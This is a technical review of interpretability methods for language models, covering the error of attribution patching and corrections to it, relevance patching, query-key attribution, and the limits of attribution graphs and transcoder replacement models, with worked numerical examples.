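$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|},$$

the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. It is 1 in the example, which means that the correction is as large as the estimate. For the saturated attention weight it is about 5, a clear warning. But the corrected estimate there is only −0.020, still far from the true change of −0.88, because the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point in its second derivative as well as its first. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a multi-step version, which splits the patch into equal steps and recomputes both terms at each one. Five steps give −0.95. Integrated gradients with ten steps, which take the same number of backward passes, give −0.82.

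They tested the correction mainly on attention heads. The table shows their results for some of the models and tasks. "Names" means working out who receives something, as in Nanda's example with Mary and John, and "facts" means recalling facts. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
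|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

With five steps, the correction works very well on names in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia-410M, the patch is so large that a single step overshoots and doubles the error, and even with five steps the error is only about a fifth lower than with attribution patching. On facts, every method leaves errors of 40% or more. Such large errors are puzzling for integrated gradients, because Zhang and Wang move one head at a time in that comparison, so the result should equal the true effect with enough steps.

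A head in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest effect on the names task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit of the 20 top-ranked heads would have left it out. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 had already flagged it. The correction helped with a few heads close to the cut-off, but it barely changed the agreement between the estimated and true rankings over all 144 heads.

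The reliability score flags most bad estimates, but it also flags many good ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The flags were much more accurate after excluding the quarter of components whose activations changed least.

### What the correction saves

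On nine tasks in smaller models, the five-step correction tied with ten-step integrated gradients on seven and beat it on two. Zhang and Wang also report that on Pythia-410M the correction had an error of 18.0%, compared with 18.5% for integrated gradients with 35 steps, and used less than a third of the computation. But integrated gradients with ten steps had an error of only 17.3%, lower than both, so the 35-step version is a poor benchmark.

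Correcting a gradient score can take more computation than patching each component exactly. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so a correction that moves each head separately in ten steps takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one GPU for a task, and call it infeasible. Patching each head directly takes 1,024 forward passes and has no approximation error. A correction is therefore useful only if it covers many components in each pass.

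Zhang and Wang correct the gradient's estimate with a product $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the metric and $\delta$ is the change that patching makes to the components. They compute this product once for all the components together and take each component's part of it, but the joint product also includes interactions between components. For example, suppose the metric is $s_1 s_2$ and patching changes each source from 1 to 2. Patching $s_1$ alone raises the metric by exactly 1, as the gradient predicts. The correction adds 0.5 from the interaction, which raises the estimate to 1.5. Avoiding this error requires a separate product for each component or some way of removing the interactions, and either takes more computation.

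### Where the curvature is

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to layers downstream of the patched component. In three model families, the curvature of the metric with respect to a neuron's preactivation was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The two curvatures were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$), and a correction based on the neuron's curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

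If $z$ is the preactivation, $f$ the activation function and $G$ everything the network computes afterwards, the metric's curvature is

$$M''(z) = G''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2 + G'(f(z))\,f''(z).$$

A correction computed only from the patched neuron leaves out the first term, which is the whole error in the example with $a^2$. But the local correction that Zhang and Wang tested, $\frac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, also leaves out the factor $G'$. It predicts a change in the neuron's output, not in the metric, so its failure is only weak evidence about how a correctly scaled local correction would perform.

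Their other results suggest that much of the error for neurons comes from the neuron's own activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when they scored neurons before the activation function and 4.3% when they scored them after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. The activation function is the only extra step in the first case, so scoring neurons after it, as Kramár and colleagues do, removes most of the error without a second-order term. Head outputs enter the residual stream linearly, so any error in estimating their effects must come from later layers.

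Zhang and Wang's comparison with AtP\* calls for the same caution. On the heads of Pythia-410M, AtP\* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. But Zhang and Wang wrote their own version of AtP\*. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original blocks gradients one layer at a time. They also scored head outputs, while the attention fix in AtP\* is for queries and keys. In addition, GradDrop is meant to keep important components from being missed, and this can make individual estimates less accurate.

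### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, the method in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing an output among its inputs one layer at a time. That technique's rules are designed to keep the total credit the same from layer to layer. Like the gradient, the coefficient comes from a single backward pass and is multiplied by the change in activation.

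| Operation | Ordinary gradient | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Includes changes in the denominator | Holds the denominator fixed |
| Attention | Includes changes in the attention weights | Holds the weights fixed |
| GELU or SiLU activation | Uses the slope | Uses the output divided by the input |
| Product of two branches | Credits each branch in full | Credits each branch by half |

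The first two rules are the same simplifications that make attribution graphs linear. The third replaces the slope of the activation function with its output divided by its input, which helps where the function is nearly flat. At an input of −0.75, a GELU outputs −0.170 and its slope is almost zero (0.0008). If patching moves the input to 0, the output rises by 0.170, while the gradient predicts 0.0006. The third rule multiplies the ratio of output to input, 0.227, by the change of 0.75 to get 0.170, which is exact because the patched value is zero. If patching moves the input to 2 instead, the output rises by 2.12, while the rule predicts 0.62 and the gradient 0.002.

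Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task, in eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. This was an extreme case, but relevance patching was also better for MLP outputs and the residual stream in the other models. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. Patching a whole layer is a hard test for gradients because it makes a large change.

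A high correlation shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but not that they have the right size. Estimates that were all ten times the true effects would still have a correlation of 1. Because relevance patching holds attention weights fixed, its scores omit a component's effect on where later heads attend. Attribution patching includes at least some of this effect when the softmax isn't saturated. Relevance patching also requires suitable rules for each type of model, whereas gradients don't need any.

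### Learning the error from a few exact patches

One can also keep the gradient score and estimate its error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that the errors of different components on one prompt often have the same sign. They patch a sample of components from across the range of scores, take the median error, and add it to the estimate for every component they haven't patched. If the sampled errors are −0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, they add 0.2. The mean would be 0.52 because of the one large error. They use the rest of their patching budget on the components with the largest estimates.

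On MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, with 256 exact patches per layer, adding one number to all the unchecked estimates gave an error 17% to 26% lower than spending the same computing time only on checking the largest estimates. This helps more with measuring effects than with choosing components, because it doesn't change the order of the unchecked estimates.

Each component's error also tends to recur from one prompt to the next, so averaging over a dataset doesn't remove it. For attention heads in two Qwen models recalling facts, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%, with no exact patches on the new prompts. Using the earlier measurements directly as the average effects was 6 to 15 times worse. Learning the corrections takes exact patches at the start, so it saves computation only over a few thousand prompts. Learning them seems a good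 use of a limited number of patches when a search averages scores over a large dataset.

### Gradients of the weights

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, avoid estimating the effect of a patch at all. They object that the circuit one finds depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, and that a circuit found with one sentence template may not carry over to paraphrases. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, uses several paraphrases of each example and no corrupted prompt:

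1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, and average over the paraphrases of each example.
2. For the attention heads in a layer, and separately for its MLP matrices, find the main directions that the examples' gradients share. A singular value decomposition does this, and they keep enough directions to cover 95% of the squared size of the gradients.
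3. Score each head or matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of parameters, times a measure of how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way.

The consistency measure is the length of the average gradient after scaling each example's gradient to length 1. For two examples, it is 1 if their gradients point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A layer that matters for every example can therefore get a low score if its gradient reverses between, say, singular and plural subjects.

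On twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as or better than those from edge attribution patching and its variants. For the names task in GPT-2 Small, the top ten heads all belonged to the circuit other researchers had found by hand. Testing the rankings still requires corrupted prompts, because the test replaces the activations of the top-ranked components with those from corrupted prompts and measures how much the metric changes.

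Flat regions are still a problem without the corrupted prompt. The gradient for a head's weights depends on the slope of everything downstream, so a head whose output feeds only saturated steps has a small gradient and a low score. The method also only ranks heads, so it gives no predicted effect to compare with the result of a real patch.

### Evidence for learned features

Nearly all of these results concern heads, neurons and whole layers. Kramár and colleagues did not include learned features in their study, and the evidence about such features is limited, though fairly encouraging.

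In the most direct test, reported in an appendix, Zhang and Wang patched about 2,500 SAE features in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small on the names task. Estimates from plain attribution patching already had a correlation of 0.9999 with the true effects in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. The second-order correction removed more than 80% of the small remaining error.

Estimates seem to be worse near the input, as Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) followed Marks and colleagues' procedure on the same model and report the same exceptions, but they give no error figures, so their result adds only modestly to the evidence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used Marks and colleagues' SAEs to find circuits for subject-verb agreement. Relevance patching needed only one backward pass to produce circuits about as faithful as those from integrated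 gradients with ten steps. That test measures the faithfulness of whole circuits, which can be high even if many individual scores are wrong.

Gradient scores are probably more accurate for features than for larger components because patching a feature makes a smaller change. In the example with $a^2$, patching $a$ from 1 to 3 has an effect of 8, which the gradient underestimates by half. Suppose ten features each contribute 0.2 to that change. Patching one of them raises the metric by 0.44, and the gradient estimate is 0.4, an error of 9%. However, the ten true effects add up to only 4.4 of the full 8. The other 3.6 comes from interactions between the features, which even exact single-feature effects leave out.

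These tests also measure each feature's effect on the model's output. The effect of one SAE feature on another passes through the target feature's activation function, which is flat whenever the target is inactive. Zhang and Wang mention the SAE's nonlinearity as a further source of curvature but leave measuring it to later work. The near-perfect correlations in GPT-2 Small are therefore weak evidence about whether an edge score matches the effect of patching that edge.

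## Connections that attribution leaves out

An attribution graph can omit the step that decides the model's answer, even though the graph's edges are exact within the replacement model. That step may set an attention pattern, keep a feature inactive, have a backup that hides its effect, or run through the part of the activation that the learned features fail to reconstruct. A more accurate estimate of the attribution score can't recover connections that the score doesn't cover.

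### Why a head attends where it does

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output and to features that promote "Sally" as the next word. It shows that attention copied the name forward, but not why any head attended to that name. Heads probably attended to "Sally" because it came straight after an earlier "Aunt", and the prompt ends with "Aunt". Older methods could explain this in two-layer transformers, and the researchers concede that their graph might be a step backwards here.

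In that example a reader can guess the missing part, but in many others nobody can. Ameisen and colleagues also asked the model in which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to features on the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers searched by hand and found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

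Freezing the attention patterns causes this gap. When the attention weights are held constant, attribution leaves out a feature's effect on them. Averaging more graphs can't help, because every graph lacks the same edges. Using different units doesn't help by itself either. Arora, Wu and colleagues build their circuits from neurons instead of transcoder features, but they also freeze attention.

### Query-key attributions and head loadings

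Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, attribute the attention scores themselves. A head computes its score for two token positions as the dot product of a query, from the position that receives information, and a key, from the position that supplies it. Both are linear functions of the residual stream. If we write the stream at each position as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

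$$S = x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Feature $i$ is at the query position and feature $j$ is at the key position. Each feature has an activation $a$ and a direction $d$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term in the sum is a query-key attribution.

Suppose the final "Aunt" has a feature with activation 2, "Sally" has a feature for names of aunts and uncles with activation 3, and the head's coefficient for this pair is 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the score for "Sally". If every name also gets 1 from a general preference for names, "Sally" scores 4 and another name, "Tom", scores 1. If the head can attend only to these two positions, the softmax gives "Sally" 95% of the attention.

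The second half of the method identifies which heads carry each edge. This is hard with transcoders, because an edge can span many layers. Across five layers with 12 heads each, a vector can pass through any head or skip the layer, which makes more than 370,000 routes even if we ignore the choice of positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. The part of an edge that head $h$ carries, its head loading, is then

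$$a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^\top O_h V_h\,v_s\big)\,\alpha_h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features, $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the matrices with which the head reads and writes, and $\alpha_h(p_s,p_t)$ is its attention weight between the two positions.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry the edges to the output seem to combine a rule for attending to any name with a rule for attending to names of aunts and uncles. Another set of heads had earlier marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. Their attention scores came mainly from features for first names on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.

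The researchers then removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally", but only where they entered the keys of the heads with high loadings. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. This tests the missing step fairly directly, because the features' other effects stayed intact. The test required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads.

For the multiple-choice question, the heads with high loadings respond to features for correct answers on the key side. They do so whatever the query, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues report that suppressing these features on option B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer, which supports the mechanism they had guessed before they could test it.

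Head loadings can also show a difference that the sources of the edges don't. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features behind the answer draw on broadly similar features of the word "banana", but different heads carry the edges. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of both sets moved their attention as expected and changed the answer from yes to no.

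These are hand-picked case studies in one model, so they don't tell us how often the method works. It also has several costs:

- The SAEs give up the linear edges through MLP blocks that transcoders provide, so those edges may hold only for the prompt at hand.
- The number of terms grows quickly. With 100 active features at each position, a head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions, and a 20-token prompt has 210 combinations of query and key position.
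- The attributions explain a score, but attention also depends on the competing scores. If a third position in the earlier example scored 7, the weight on "Sally" would drop from 95% to 5% with no change in its own score. The researchers can inspect the other scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

The number of pairs may be less of an obstacle than it seems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) precomputed the coefficients for pairs of features in an attention head and found them quite sparse. Between two positions in a sample text, one pair interacted far more strongly than any other, which is encouraging but only one example. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for matching query and key features without any training, which would at least remove the computation needed to train sparse autoencoders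 at every layer.

Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses further training to make attention sparse. In the retrained model's graph for a prompt about opposites, five query-key pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution from the features for "large" to the output "small". Five pairs are few enough to examine one by one, and the features behind them broadly matched what Kamath and colleagues had found for antonyms. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model, and the original may attend for different reasons.

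Attribution that holds attention patterns fixed cannot show which features produced them, however good the features are. Showing this requires a different score, which assigns credit to pairs of features. Better features make those pairs easier to interpret.

### Features that stay inactive

Attribution graphs normally include only active features, which keeps them small but leaves out features whose inactivity affected the answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin (an unfamiliar name) plays, a group of "can't answer" features is active and the model declines to say. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppress that group, and the model answers "Basketball". This suppression is part of why the model answers, but the default graph for the Jordan prompt doesn't show it.

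Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 4 from features that are active on any question to the assistant, and −6 from the features for Michael Jordan. Its preactivation is −2, so its activation is 0. The edge of −6 into the feature is easy to compute, but the feature's outgoing edges are all multiplied by its activation of 0, so a search that works backwards from "Basketball" never reaches it. Without the Jordan features, the preactivation would be 4 and the feature would push the model towards an apology.

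The hard part is knowing which inactive feature to examine, since the largest transcoder for this model has 30 million. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the choice with pairs of prompts:

1. Write two prompts that differ in the property of interest, here a known and an unknown name.
2. Collect the features that are active on at least one of them.
3. Add the ones that are inactive on the prompt under study to its graph, and compute their incoming edges.

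The comparison revealed the "can't answer" features because they were active for Batkin, and the incoming edges on the Jordan prompt showed what suppressed them. Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-entity features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a sport, apparently at random. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it express uncertainty. The changes had to be large compared with the features' usual activations, which suggests that the circuit is incomplete.

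With the other prompt as the baseline, a feature that goes from 4 to 0 can receive credit for being off. But the method finds only features that differ between the two prompts. It misses features that are suppressed on both, so the researcher already needs some idea of what the model might otherwise have done.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching without a hypothesis by ablating the active features one at a time and noting which inactive features switch on. A 20-token prompt with 100 active features per position would need about 2,000 runs, which is feasible. But the search fails when there is more than one suppressor. If features for basketball also contributed −6 in the example above, the preactivation would be −8, and removing either group would leave it at −2, so the feature would stay off.

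Here it can help to use prompts on which the suppressed feature is active, since it would stay inactive on more prompts of the same kind. Averages over prompts that activate the feature still need careful interpretation, because TWERA and similar scores count only the inputs on which the target is active. Better features wouldn't solve the problem, because the "can't answer" feature is correctly inactive when the model knows the answer.

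### Redundant causes

Two suppressors that are each sufficient alone are an example of a more general difficulty. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods in interpretability use a counterfactual test, which removes the cause and checks whether the effect disappears. He illustrates the test's weakness with an old example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. If either rock is removed, the other still breaks the bottle, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the OR target has the same structure.

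In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's matters only if hers is missing. Mueller says that a single ablation would find the first cause and miss the backup, which is true if the backup restores only part of the effect. If it restores the whole effect, ablating either cause alone changes nothing, and the search misses both.

A search that works backwards from the output and keeps only what passes the test will drop redundant branches, along with everything that feeds them. Mueller argues that this is worse than losing a random sample of connections, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The resulting circuits would then be consistently wrong about the more redundantly stored kinds.

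It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller notes that researchers had already found preemption in language models but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When several causes produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each contribution can still be measured. The partly redundant "an" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are close to an example of simultaneous overdetermination.

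More varied data can separate causes that only happen to coincide. Mueller imagines two neurons that both promote the names of countries, one detecting geographical terms and the other political terms. They look interchangeable on texts about geopolitics, but on a wider range of texts each would sometimes act alone. More data won't separate components that always act together, but if they are fragments of one concept that an SAE has split, a better set of features could merge them into a single node.

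A different score can also help. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines patching in both directions. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and denoising does the reverse. The table gives the size of each source's gradient score for the earlier AND and OR targets and for a plain sum, when both sources are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one.

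| Target | Noising | Denoising |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 |

Edges that only noising finds belong to ANDs, edges that only denoising finds belong to ORs, and edges that both find belong to sums. According to Chen and colleagues, existing methods mostly use noising, so they miss some or all of the edges in each OR. Adding denoising multiplies the computation by a constant and avoids testing every combination of edges. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ORs typically joined backup paths for the same function, and ANDs joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

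The classification depends on the two searches being equally strict. If the cut-off for denoising is too high, an edge that belongs to a sum appears only in the noising circuit and is mistaken for part of an AND. Chen and colleagues use a misalignment score to check for this. Their claim that any circuit can be built from these three types is too strong, because no combination of them is active only when exactly one of two sources is on.

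Mueller recommends a similar test for settings without matched prompts, which ablates a component when it is active and injects activation into it when it isn't. A component belongs in the graph if removing it weakens the behaviour or adding it produces the behaviour. Injection would detect both rocks, although an artificially large activation may also produce effects that never occur in normal use.

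### Compensation after an ablation

When researchers remove a component from a language model, other components often seem to compensate. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stopped attending to the name, a head in a later layer began to do so. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Earlier researchers named this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

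*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures part of this apparent repair in GPT-2 XL. In the undamaged model, some heads lower the correct answer's lead by 0.41 logits, about 9% of the total. Ablating the ten most important retrieval heads, which fetch information from the context, weakened this effect by 0.32 logits. Some of the apparent repair therefore came from components that lowered the lead less after the damage. The rest came from other components that contribute more after the damage, and from the final normalisation.

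Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition is the general explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers varied the strength $\lambda$ of these neurons' signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each of 81 units further along supported the verdict. They fitted the line

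$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda.$$

A unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1$ contributes −0.5 in the normal model and 0.5 once the signal is gone. This looks like a backup switching on, but the unit responds to the signal in the same way throughout. A true backup's contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened and then switch on.

Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others well. This is good evidence that opposition of this kind exists and varies smoothly, but weaker evidence for a general explanation, because Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. On the task of choosing the right name in GPT-2 Small, three of the ten heads they could test didn't follow the line.

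The two explanations affect a search differently. Suppose a source adds 5 to the output directly, and a unit that opposes it subtracts 2 in response. Ablating the source lowers the output by only 3, but an attribution graph that covers the route between them contains both paths, so nothing is missing as long as the search keeps negative edges. Suppose instead that the backup is $\text{ReLU}(4 - s)$ and the source's activation $s$ is 5. The backup is then inactive until the source is removed, so, as with other inactive features, a new score for active features won't find it. The researcher has to ablate the source and run the search again.

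### When two real edges don't make a chain

Mueller's second argument is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive, so even if every step in a path is real, the end may not depend on the start. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. The hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

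Suppose node A in a network raises node B by 3, B passes this increase on to the output, and A also lowers the output by 3 directly. The edges from A to B and from B to the output are both correct, but removing A doesn't change the output. Ranking nodes by absolute influence would still put A near the top.

If A affects B and B affects the output, we can conclude that A affects the output through B when A can set B to any of its possible values and every route from A to the output passes through B. A single feature rarely meets these conditions, because many other features affect B and many routes go around it. The whole residual stream does meet them, but it is far too large to interpret as one node. Mueller therefore advises reading each edge as a claim about only the two nodes it connects. A separate test is needed to show whether A affects the output through B.

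The opposite policy, keeping only nodes that clearly affect the output, has a drawback too. Marks and colleagues found a circuit in Pythia-70M for continuing numbered lists, such as predicting "4" after items 1 to 3. One of its key features, an attention-layer feature that promotes the next number in a sequence, had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't show how the model computes that feature. Mueller repeated their procedure with the feature's activation as the metric instead of the output. The new circuit runs from features for particular numbers, to features for lists of numbers in any order, to features for increasing sequences. A parallel chain runs from features for commas in general to features for commas in lists of numbers.

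This shows that a different target can recover missing steps. The earlier features may still have affected the output, but too weakly to pass the threshold. The new circuit also contained features for a citation format that was common in the texts Mueller used, and tracing every intermediate feature would add many such details. Mueller recommends using more varied data to filter them out, and separate test data to check that the remaining steps generalize.

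### Trails that end in an error node

The other omissions involve features that a better search could in principle reach. Tracing stops at an error node because error nodes have no incoming edges.

*Cross-Layer TopK* gives the best available average of how much influence error nodes carry. Its best transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base had a completeness score of 0.902, so error nodes supplied only about a tenth of the input at a typical important node. But its replacement score was 0.617, which means that 38% of the influence on the output started in error nodes. If a tenth of the input is unexplained at every step, only about 59% of the influence is still explained after five steps.

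Lower reconstruction error usually raises the replacement score, but not always. In the same comparison, a transcoder that left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained scored slightly higher (0.589) than one that left 27.6% unexplained (0.577). The first had 452 active features per token and the second had 360, so influence had more routes through features in the first. Error also varies by layer. With an equal number of active features in each layer, the unexplained share was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 of the model's 36, and under 4% in the last layer.

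An average can hide prompts on which the method fails completely. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in text with garbled letters and scattered capitals, to write a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. In the graph, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. They think the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. Someone studying how models handle disguised requests would want an explanation for prompts like this one.

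Error nodes also limit how much the remedy for attention can explain. Kamath and colleagues showed that heads attend to features for correct answers, and tried to find out how the model computes those features. In the graph, they found features for 1945 as the end of the war and features on the relevant words of the question. But error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't work out the mechanism in more detail.

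No change to the edge score would fix this. A score can measure how much an error node contributes, and an ablation can confirm that the node matters, but neither shows what information it carries. Averaging over more prompts doesn't help either, because the error vector differs from prompt to prompt. Training the transcoder on more text like the prompt in question might help, at least in cases like the garbled request.

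Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained variance only slowly. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, doubling the number of features lowered it by about 11%, and doubling the number of features active at once lowered it by about 9%. If the first trend continued well beyond the sizes tested, halving the unexplained variance would take about 76 times as many features. Feature splitting would also spread some of the recovered connections over a larger number of weaker edges.

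## Testing whether the circuits found are real and stable

The connections an attribution graph does include may also be wrong, because the graph describes a replacement model and not the original. One check is to change a feature in the original model and see whether other features respond as the graph implies. Another is to repeat the search on different data and see whether it finds the same circuit.

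### Predicting the effect of an ablation

In the first check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They compared each change with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature, summed over all paths between the two. The rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier comes from this test. It is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly. On three example prompts, few pairs of features had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

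A correlation of 0.72 makes influence a good guide to which pairs are worth testing. It doesn't test whether the signs are right, because influence has no sign and the researchers took the absolute value of each change. A source that excites its target in the graph could inhibit it in the original model and still count as a success. Like the correlations for relevance patching, this one also doesn't test sizes.

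The method also guarantees some of the agreement. The researchers held attention patterns fixed and applied each ablation by setting the MLP outputs of three layers, starting with the source's own, to precomputed values. For a target that reads from the residual stream at the end of that range, the ablation has to agree with the direct edge, as in the acronym example. The correlation combines such pairs with more distant ones that could disagree, so separate figures for near and distant pairs would be more informative. The comparison also excludes features that were inactive before the ablation, because the researchers divided each change by the target's original activation.

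### Comparing how two models respond

A second experiment tests the replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model at a single token position, then compared the effects in later layers. The error vectors make the two models identical before the change, so any later difference comes from how they respond to it. Some changes were in random directions. Others came from altering earlier features, which the researchers consider the most realistic kind of change.

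One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares directions. It is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random directions in a large space. The error also depends on length. If the predicted change is $k$ times as long as the true one and their cosine similarity is $c$, the error as a fraction of the true change's squared length is

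$$k^2 - 2kc + 1.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and the right length ($k = 1$), the error is 0.4, so the two reported figures are consistent. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. The replacement model therefore correctly predicts much of the response one layer later, though the similarity was as low as 0.6 for some layers and types of change.

The discrepancies compound over further layers, so the predicted direction gradually gets worse and the predicted length can become badly wrong. If the predicted change is three times too long and the cosine similarity is 0.6, the error is 6.4, much worse than predicting no change. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators cause the error in length. In the original model, these denominators would rise as the stream got longer and shrink the change again.

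Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but the directions of their responses were slightly less accurate and the lengths were worse. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the replacement model will respond correctly to an intervention. The figures are also averages over many changes, so they can't confirm any particular edge. They suggest more caution about claims involving paths through many layers than about those involving paths through only a few.

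### The same activations by another mechanism

A transcoder is trained to match an MLP block's outputs on the training data, but it may compute them differently. Suppose the block copies a variable $x$ to its output, and another variable $y$ equals $x$ on every training input. A transcoder that copies $y$ instead has no error on the training data. But if we ablate $x$, the block's output falls to zero, while the transcoder's doesn't change. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the two respond to such interventions.

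Cross-layer transcoders can introduce another error because one feature can write to many layers. In the earlier example, this shortened the chain of Copenhagen features. Models may need such chains because the residual stream grows from layer to layer and normalisation divides by its size, so old information fades unless later layers write it again more strongly.

In this invented example, layer 1 writes a signal of 1, and each of the next two layers adds as much as it reads. A cross-layer feature in layer 1 can produce the same values by writing 1, 1 and 2 to the three layers. We then subtract 0.5 from the stream after layer 1.

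| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cross-layer feature | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Original model, 0.5 removed | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-layer feature, 0.5 removed | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The reconstruction is perfect, but the change lowers the original signal by 2 and the replacement's by only 0.5. The cross-layer feature has already fixed what it will write to later layers, so it can't respond to the change. A chain of per-layer features could get this right.

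This is probably not the main cause of the discrepancies. If it were, per-layer transcoders should respond much more faithfully, but the directions were about equally accurate for both kinds of transcoder. Per-layer transcoders had a lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones the errors compounded slightly faster. The main cause is therefore probably something that both kinds share, such as frozen normalisation or imperfect features. Shortening the chain also has an advantage, because in a per-layer graph one missing feature can break a long chain and stop the researcher from tracing it further back.

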